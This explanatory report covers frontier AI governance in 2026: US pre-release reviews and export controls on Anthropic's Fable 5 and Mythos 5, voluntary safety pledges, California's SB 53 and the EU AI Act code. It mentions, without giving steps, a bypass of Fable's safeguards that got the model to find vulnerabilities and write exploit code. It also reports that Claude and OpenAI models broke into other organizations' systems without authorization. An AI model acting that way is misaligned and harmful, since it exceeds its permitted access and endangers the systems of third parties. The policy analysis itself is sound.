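The Trump administration came to office opposed to rules of this kind. On his first day back, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included mandatory information-sharing with the government, the news site NOTUS reported. His administration changed its tone after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the intelligence community.

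Anthropic had given 50 organizations a preview of Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. When it proposed adding another 70, the White House objected, according to DeepLearning.AI's *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It objected on national security grounds and because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second reason is more the concern of a large customer than of a regulator. The administration had not yet issued any order on reviewing such releases.

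Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on June 2. A draft in May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version allows 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That is much closer to the industry's number than to the draft's, so developers had some bargaining power while officials were writing the order.

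The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this determination while they are still building the model. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers can also work with officials to choose these partners, who get early access partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, so the public release may come later.

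CAISI has no named role in this process. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission. The companies that had just signed testing agreements with CAISI therefore had to deal with another agency on the most important decision.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory licence for releasing one. But the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to impose licence requirements, and it creates no right that a company could enforce against the government in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the order as "voluntary in form" in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "mandatory implications". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used one of the powers the order had left in place.

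### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of the behavior its safeguards are meant to block.

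Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

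Anthropic objected that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what prompted the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

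Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the directive kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it.

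On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why one narrow bypass justified a recall.

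Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the models no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to important models and their safeguards, with its staff working beside the evaluators. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to send it threat reports before publishing them. It offered dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

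Anthropic might have offered some of this even without the controls, since it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the list includes no promise from the government about when it would use export controls again, how much notice it would give or what evidence it would show, so Anthropic gained no public protection against another suspension.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

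The government stayed closely involved in releases after June. It worked with OpenAI before the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

On July 17, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (summarized in Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). Both developers had previously chosen the users of their cybersecurity models themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. Now the government had to approve their choices through a program called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

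CNBC's report relied on two unnamed people, but Anthropic's own account supports part of it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations only after the government approved, and it was still coordinating with officials on the rest of its Glasswing partners after the export controls ended. The June order described developers and officials choosing partners together. Requiring government approval goes further, because officials can then reject a customer the developer wants to serve.

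The order also called for a voluntary framework by August 1 setting the terms of government access. An official said on August 3 that it was complete, and the next day the White House went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The White House did not plan to show it to anyone else, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are, as Fortune pointed out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that it exempts lower-cost open models.

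By early September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the White House framework for testing AI models to be published, as Stan wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it appears not to have been published since. The administration has since been more open about the Joint Commitment, a separate set of pledges that six companies signed in September. In December, its AI task force and those companies agreed on dates for carrying out the pledges.

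Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of that task force, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A developer in a dispute with one department may therefore end up discussing its next model with the same official.

### Effects outside the United States

Foreign users and governments took no part in the June negotiations, although the directive was aimed at foreigners. Earlier US controls had mostly covered chips and computing equipment, as *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*, from the Philippine outlet Inquirer, noted. A ban on chip exports mainly limits what a country can build later, while the June directive ended a service people were already using the same evening it arrived.

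The order did limited damage because Anthropic's other models remained available, other companies sold comparable ones, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. A hospital or ministry that had tried Fable for three days could return to what it had used before. The same order would have done much more harm a year later, after foreign administrations had built their systems around the model.

Foreign users also benefited because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. Americans therefore lost access too, which gave the government an extra reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Once developers have such controls, the government could cut off only foreigners, and it would face less pressure at home to restore the service.

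The government began restoring access to Mythos 5 with US organizations. On June 30, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its remaining partners in the US and abroad. Mythos helps users find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do, so a foreign bank waiting for approval would have gone without that help for longer than an American bank on the approved list.

Friendly governments had no clear exemption. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the directive covered British citizens along with all other foreigners. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework.

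A better contract with Anthropic would have done little for these states. Even a contract that required the company to keep its service running could not override an order from the US government. To protect itself against such an order, a state would need a promise from the US government or a substitute that neither that government nor the company could switch off, such as a model on the state's own computers.

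### The cost of refusing

The testing program is legally voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign with CAISI or to join the August framework without breaking the law. Whether declining is a practical option depends on how much it would raise the risk of a ban.

Suppose that cooperating with a review costs a developer the equivalent of 10 days' sales of a new model, through delay and staff time. A suspension would cost it 60 days' sales, including customers who do not come back. The developer does better by cooperating if refusal raises the chance of a suspension by more than 10/60, or about 17 percentage points. More generally, it should cooperate when

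(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a suspension if it refuses, *q* the chance if it cooperates, *L* the loss from a suspension and *c* the cost of cooperating. The government does not need to make an explicit threat. It is enough that developers believe *p* is well above *q*.

They had reasons to believe it by the summer. The government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing a contract term. In May, people at the top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) said the labs saw a need to do so "to avoid more draconian steps". After June, they also knew that a suspension could take effect the same day.

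In the June case, Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the government suspended the model anyway. The case is evidence about *q*, the risk that remains after a developer cooperates, and does not directly show the consequences of refusing. If *q* were as high as *p*, cooperating would give a developer no protection. A government that wants developers to volunteer therefore has to spare those that do, and developers have to be able to see this. GPT-5.6 and Google's cybersecurity model are more encouraging examples, but two releases within a few weeks are limited evidence.

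Going to court would have been too slow to help much. In the Pentagon case, Anthropic won an emergency order in San Francisco 17 days after it sued, which was quick for a court. The export controls lasted 18 days. A company in this position can usually get its product back sooner by negotiating, even if it expects to win in court.

Developers gain something from cooperating. Government testers have classified knowledge of real attackers that companies lack, and a successful review may reassure customers. Developers also did well in bargaining over the length of the review. Their bargaining position is much weaker once a model is on sale, because a suspension then disrupts customers who already rely on it.

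### The case for speed and the problem of secrecy

A government that learns of a dangerous flaw in a released model has good reason to act before explaining why. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone found a general way around Fable's safeguards, a very large number of people could gain nearly the same ability, and officials could not undo the attacks that followed. A detailed public explanation might also teach attackers the technique.

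The danger was real, as Forlini's reporting shows: OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. There is also a case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold.

These arguments are strongest in the first days. On the evening of the directive, Anthropic thought that other models had the capability described in the Amazon report, and government testers could probably have checked this within a week. An order that lapsed after a week unless officials gave the company written reasons would have been just as fast, and it would have limited the harm from a mistake. The Center for American Progress has proposed stronger safeguards for restrictions on models, including mandatory disclosures,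 access to the courts and a way for Congress to override a restriction. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process.

The risk of helping attackers does not explain why the whole framework is secret, because officials could publish how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal and what agencies may do with the results without revealing anything about a jailbreak. The June order required terms on confidentiality and on how the government may use a model it receives. Because those terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government may use a developer's submission as evidence for a later ban. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that such an important technology should not be governed by rules that are both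 secret and voluntary.

Secrecy also weakens the effect of reputation, which is one of the few things that can hold a government to its word. Breaking a published promise damages a government's reputation with every developer, but if the promise is secret, only the participants know it was broken, and they may keep quiet because they need the government's approval for their next release. They also could not easily sue, since the order gives them no enforceable rights.

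Some companies outside the group may not volunteer for a review because they do not know enough about what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The reported exemption for lower-cost open models might spare many of them, but it is known only from a leak, so a small developer would find it hard to rely on when planning an expensive training run. The developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. The NSA would then measure the model against a classified threshold, and officials would decide how much of the assessment to share.

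## Voluntary safety commitments signed by groups of companies

The White House has kept its August 2026 testing framework private, but many of the same companies have also made joint safety promises in public. Four sets stand out. The Biden White House collected the first in 2023. The second, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from an international summit in Seoul in 2024. President Trump and six companies signed the third, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29, 2026. The fourth, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on November 9.

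All four commitments are voluntary, so none sets a penalty for breaking it. They differ in how much they require of a company and in how easily an outsider could detect a breach.

### Who signed

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, and four joined later. The Seoul group was more international and included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

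Only six companies signed Trump's Joint Commitment: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign this one.

The list of endorsers of the Paris Call changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies on the first day and described the statement as still open to endorsements. The next morning, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The wording also varies slightly between versions. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version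 does not.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The Paris Call therefore lacks the US government, which has the most power over most frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all four sets of commitments.

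| Commitments | Companies | Notable absences | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | xAI | None | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 | Apple, DeepSeek | February 2025, for a safety framework | Nobody; companies report on themselves |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | 6 | Microsoft, Amazon | None in the text | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9, plus nine governments | US, China, Google, Meta | None | Outside evaluators "where appropriate", and national authorities |

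### What the companies promised

All four documents deal with outside testing. In 2023 the companies promised internal and external red-teaming before releasing a model, meaning that testers would deliberately try to make it misbehave. At Seoul they agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the Paris Call, developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in a way that fits their existing practices. A company could refuse nearly any test and still say it had kept this promise.

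The Joint Commitment is firmer and sets out "four layers of controls and audits". A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company must then "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An independent board committee receives all the reports. An auditor who examines a company's whole system of controls may find problems that a test of one model would miss. But the company chooses the auditor, and none of the layers requires it to publish the findings.

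The companies promised more openness in the other documents. The 2023 commitments call for public reports on the capabilities and limitations of each significant new model. The Seoul commitments call for companies to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or disproportionately reveal commercial secrets. Signatories of the Paris Call agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository would help a government that cannot afford its own testers, if the companies put enough in it.

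Only the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below them. This is the strongest promise in the four documents, but each company sets its own thresholds, so one that wants to keep going can set them high. Under the Paris Call, developers are to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training, but the document gives no conditions for using them.

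The Joint Commitment has no stopping rule, although several of the companies' leaders had suggested that the industry should slow down. It does promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which clearly responds to earlier incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

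The Paris Call words some commitments more weakly than others. Developers "commit" to disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms, but they only "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of open models, and "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and of protecting internal researchers. The promise on reporting serious incidents would be hard to break, because the signatories only recognize the value of better arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

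Governments promise very little in these documents. Trump signed the Joint Commitment as president, but its duties fall on the companies. In the Paris Call, policymakers commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognize a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders. None of the four documents limits what a government may do to a developer, or what a developer may do to a country that depends on it.

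### Deadlines, checks and breaches

Only the Seoul commitments set a deadline, which required companies to publish their safety frameworks, including the thresholds, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. About a dozen companies had done so by that spring. Some signatories were late or never published anything, but the deadline let outsiders count how many had complied. The Joint Commitment gives no date for any of its four layers, and the companies agreed only to meet regularly to update their standards.

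The 2023 commitments apply to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, but the text does not settle whether that means the frontier of 2023 or one that moves as models improve. The commitments cover every important model today if the frontier is fixed at 2023, but if it moves, they would not apply to a company that releases the second-best model in the world.

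Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing the Joint Commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it is very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad uses of AI. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which is the agency best placed to bring a legal case over a broken pledge like this because it can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

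Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board that could demand documents and publish its findings would improve the pledge considerably, even if it could not fine companies.

In Paris, the signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognized. What this requires depends on the country. A developer in the European Union already has a statute and a code of practice to follow, but the promise requires nothing where the authorities have not set or recognized any standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call has too little force, and Stanciuc noted that it has no shared risk limits.

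### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) provides the best evidence on whether companies keep such promises. It scores all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was a little over 50 percent.

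OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, each at least 60 percent. They are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. These companies do the most frontier research and get the most attention from journalists and officials, so the pattern is consistent with reputation having some effect. The same pattern would also appear if larger AI developers published more about everything.

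Companies scored worst on protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

The rubric measures disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company leaves its weights unprotected. A company might have excellent security and keep the details private so that thieves cannot use them. But a customer or a small government could not distinguish that company from a careless one. OpenAI's 83 percent does not prove that it follows its policies either, since a company can publish a good policy and then ignore it. On the day OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, the New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed their staff's safety concerns some months before OpenAI's models started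 breaking into other organizations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The researchers put much of the blame on the commitments' design. The wording was often too vague to show what a company had to do, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. Some of the researchers' recommendations appeared in a later set of White House commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, so a government can write a better pledge. The Joint Commitment is an improvement in one respect, because it requires outside audits. But unless companies publish the results, a similar study of it would face the same lack of information.

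### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on March 25, 2025, and published no details of its safety tests for more than a month, according to TIME. Two weeks after the release, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) cited the Seoul promise of public transparency. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that Google had also promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023. Google had given Britain's AI Security Institute earlier Gemini models to test, but did not answer when Fortune asked whether any government institute had evaluated this one.

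In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI published their letter. One signatory, the former defence secretary Des Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treat such promises as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied, "We’re fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

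Google can defend itself on the wording of the Seoul transparency clause, which does not say how soon after a release a company must publish and has exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. The lawmakers have the better argument about the clause's purpose, because people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it. Google has a weaker defence under the 2023 commitments. Their scope is uncertain, but that does not help Google, because it advertised the model as beating its rivals by "meaningful margins".

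No one had the authority to decide who was right. The letter came five months after the release, when Google had already published the information, and the main consequence for the company was some bad press. The bad press may have affected later releases, but it was minor compared with the advantage of releasing a month ahead of its paperwork in a very competitive market.

### Why companies and governments choose pledges

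Voluntary commitments have the advantage of speed. Trump got six signatures on a one-page text at a White House meeting while Congress remained deadlocked. He also opposes new federal AI legislation, so a pledge was nearly the only new measure he could offer. He had reason to offer something because the election was five weeks away and 73 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

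Pledges are easy for a company to make and to abandon. None of the four documents needs an exit clause, because a company can stop complying at any time and nobody can sue it under the document.

A pledge may also make a statute less likely. Suppose a statute would cost a developer 20 times as much as keeping a pledge. The pledge is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the statute by more than five percentage points. But a company that doesn't sign gets the same benefit at no cost, as long as enough of its rivals sign, so each company has a reason to leave the pledge to the others. This may be why presidents like to gather the signatories in one place, where everyone can see which companies are missing.

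It is harder to know how often pledges prevent laws. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, and three years later Congress had not passed any. It might well have failed to do so even without the commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had made an earlier set of bipartisan proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The Joint Commitment itself allows for a later law, in a sentence quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026): "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

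The people behind the agreement interpreted that sentence differently. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the agreement more as complete, according to Basu.

The strong parties give up very little in a voluntary pledge. The US government keeps every power it used against Anthropic, and the developers keep control over what they build. A small state such as Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, may get better information about models, which is useful if it would otherwise have none. But if a developer then withholds the information, the state has no more power to demand it than before. A pledge hardly changes the weaker party's disagreement point (what it gets without a deal), so it does not guarantee that party a minimum outcome.

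### What a pledge can still achieve

Companies care about their reputations, and a specific promise gives critics something to hold them to. The lawmakers' complaint about Gemini would have been much weaker if Google had never signed a commitment. Employees can also cite such a promise when they argue with managers about a release date.

Pledges also spread a common vocabulary. Before 2023, few developers had a written policy on which capabilities would be too dangerous to release. Under the Seoul commitments, 20 companies in several countries agreed to write about the same things, such as thresholds, mitigations and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. The Paris Call cites and builds on the Seoul commitments, and its signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents. A shared classification matters because a regulator cannot compare two companies' accident rates if they count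 different things as accidents.

A legislature can then use the commitments' terms in a law. Legislators can more easily require something that the largest companies have already said they do, because those companies can hardly argue that it is impossible.

### How California made a promise into a duty

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the Joint Commitment. The law took effect in January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Companies have since promised both voluntarily.

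The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul commitments, explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, decide whether to deploy a model, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased weights. Most companies in the 2025 study scored zero on securing unreleased weights.

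The company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A month's delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal, though a release made mainly to evaluate a model does not count as deployment. The company may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it has removed. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

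A company breaks the law if it fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to follow its own framework. The requirement to follow its framework makes the company's promise enforceable. The law applies to Google, Meta and xAI even though none of them signed the Paris Call, because a statute applies whether or not a company agrees to it.

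But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the law requires the company to keep its promises, it also has a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine probably deters companies less than the prospect of the state's attorney general publicly accusing them of breaking their own safety rules.

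Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, but private plaintiffs have cited the act in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Their main claim, according to Duball's summary of a Wired report, is that the breach violated California's computer fraud law. They use SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its models acted autonomously. The case was new in September 2026, so it is too early to know whether a court will accept that argument.

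In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A developer that already has to comply with California's law loses little if its competitors everywhere must do the same, and it gains if one national rule replaces many different ones. Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws. If they succeeded without putting anything similar in their place, publishing and following a safety framework would be voluntary again.

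## The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

California's law makes a developer follow safety rules it writes for itself. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the duties in the law itself and adds a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. A developer that declines the code still has these duties if it puts its model on the EU market.

The Act covers many uses of AI. The most important rules for frontier developers are those for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

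### What the law requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks to the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

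The law does not specify how much testing or protection is enough, and the code fills in much of the detail. Its safety chapter requires a written risk framework, a report on each model and, in most cases, outside evaluators. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### How the code changes the disagreement point

A company that refuses the EU code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, whereas one that refuses a pledge with no legal force can carry on as before. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a company refusing the code can also expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. If the Commission later fines a provider, it has to take commitments under the code into account.

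Suppose following the code costs a developer 10 a year, and proving compliance some other way costs 14. Without the Act, refusing would cost nothing, so the developer would sign only if the gain to its reputation was worth at least 10. With the Act, signing saves it 4, so it may sign even if it dislikes both options.

With the same numbers, the developer does better by not signing once following the code costs more than 14. If the Commission accepted an effort costing only 6 from non-signatories, even a code costing 10 would lose its signatories. How strict the code can be therefore depends partly on how the Commission treats companies that have not signed it.

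The drafters also had limited legal room, because the code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", in a passage that the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes. But the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

### How the experts drafted the code

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small companies, academics, rights holders and civil society groups. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version was due in May but came out on July 10, three weeks before the legal deadline, while companies complained that EU digital rules were too burdensome, as Andrews reported for the privacy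 association IAPP.

According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters said they had focused in the third draft on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. They also made a substantive change, moving large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, where the second draft had put it, to a list of risks for companies to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters were making the protection of fundamental rights optional.

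The final code requires these signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, so the drafters partly reversed the change.

Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed the weaker drafts on the large developers. They complained that these companies had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants could do little more than submit and vote on questions online. The US government also put pressure on the Commission in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to oppose the code as it then stood.

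Specific edits are hard to trace to individual lobbyists because the experts revised the text after comments from all sides. The change on discrimination suited the developers, but there was also a legal argument for it. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

### Who signed and who refused

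A day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Google and OpenAI later signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, ServiceNow and three of Europe's better-known developers, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other ten are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

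Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and OpenAI linked its signature to its plans to expand in Europe. Google signed but worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It supported that part but thought the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. This is a surprising choice if safety testing is the most expensive part of the code. For xAI at least, disclosing and restricting training data seems to have been the greater worry.

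Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusing on these grounds is at least consistent with the law, since Meta can argue to the Commission that it meets the statutory duties without the extra measures. Christoph expected Meta to face heavier scrutiny as a result.

### Enforcement powers since August 2026

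The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to fix a problem. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. A provider under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This is in effect a second round of bargaining, in which the Commission can threaten a fine or a ban.

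Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model, including at every level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging so that the provider cannot watch what the evaluators are testing. This is much stronger access than US testers get by agreement.

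Developers also have procedural protection. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the developer see the documents the Commission relies on. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Anthropic got no comparable chance to respond before the US export controls of June 2026.

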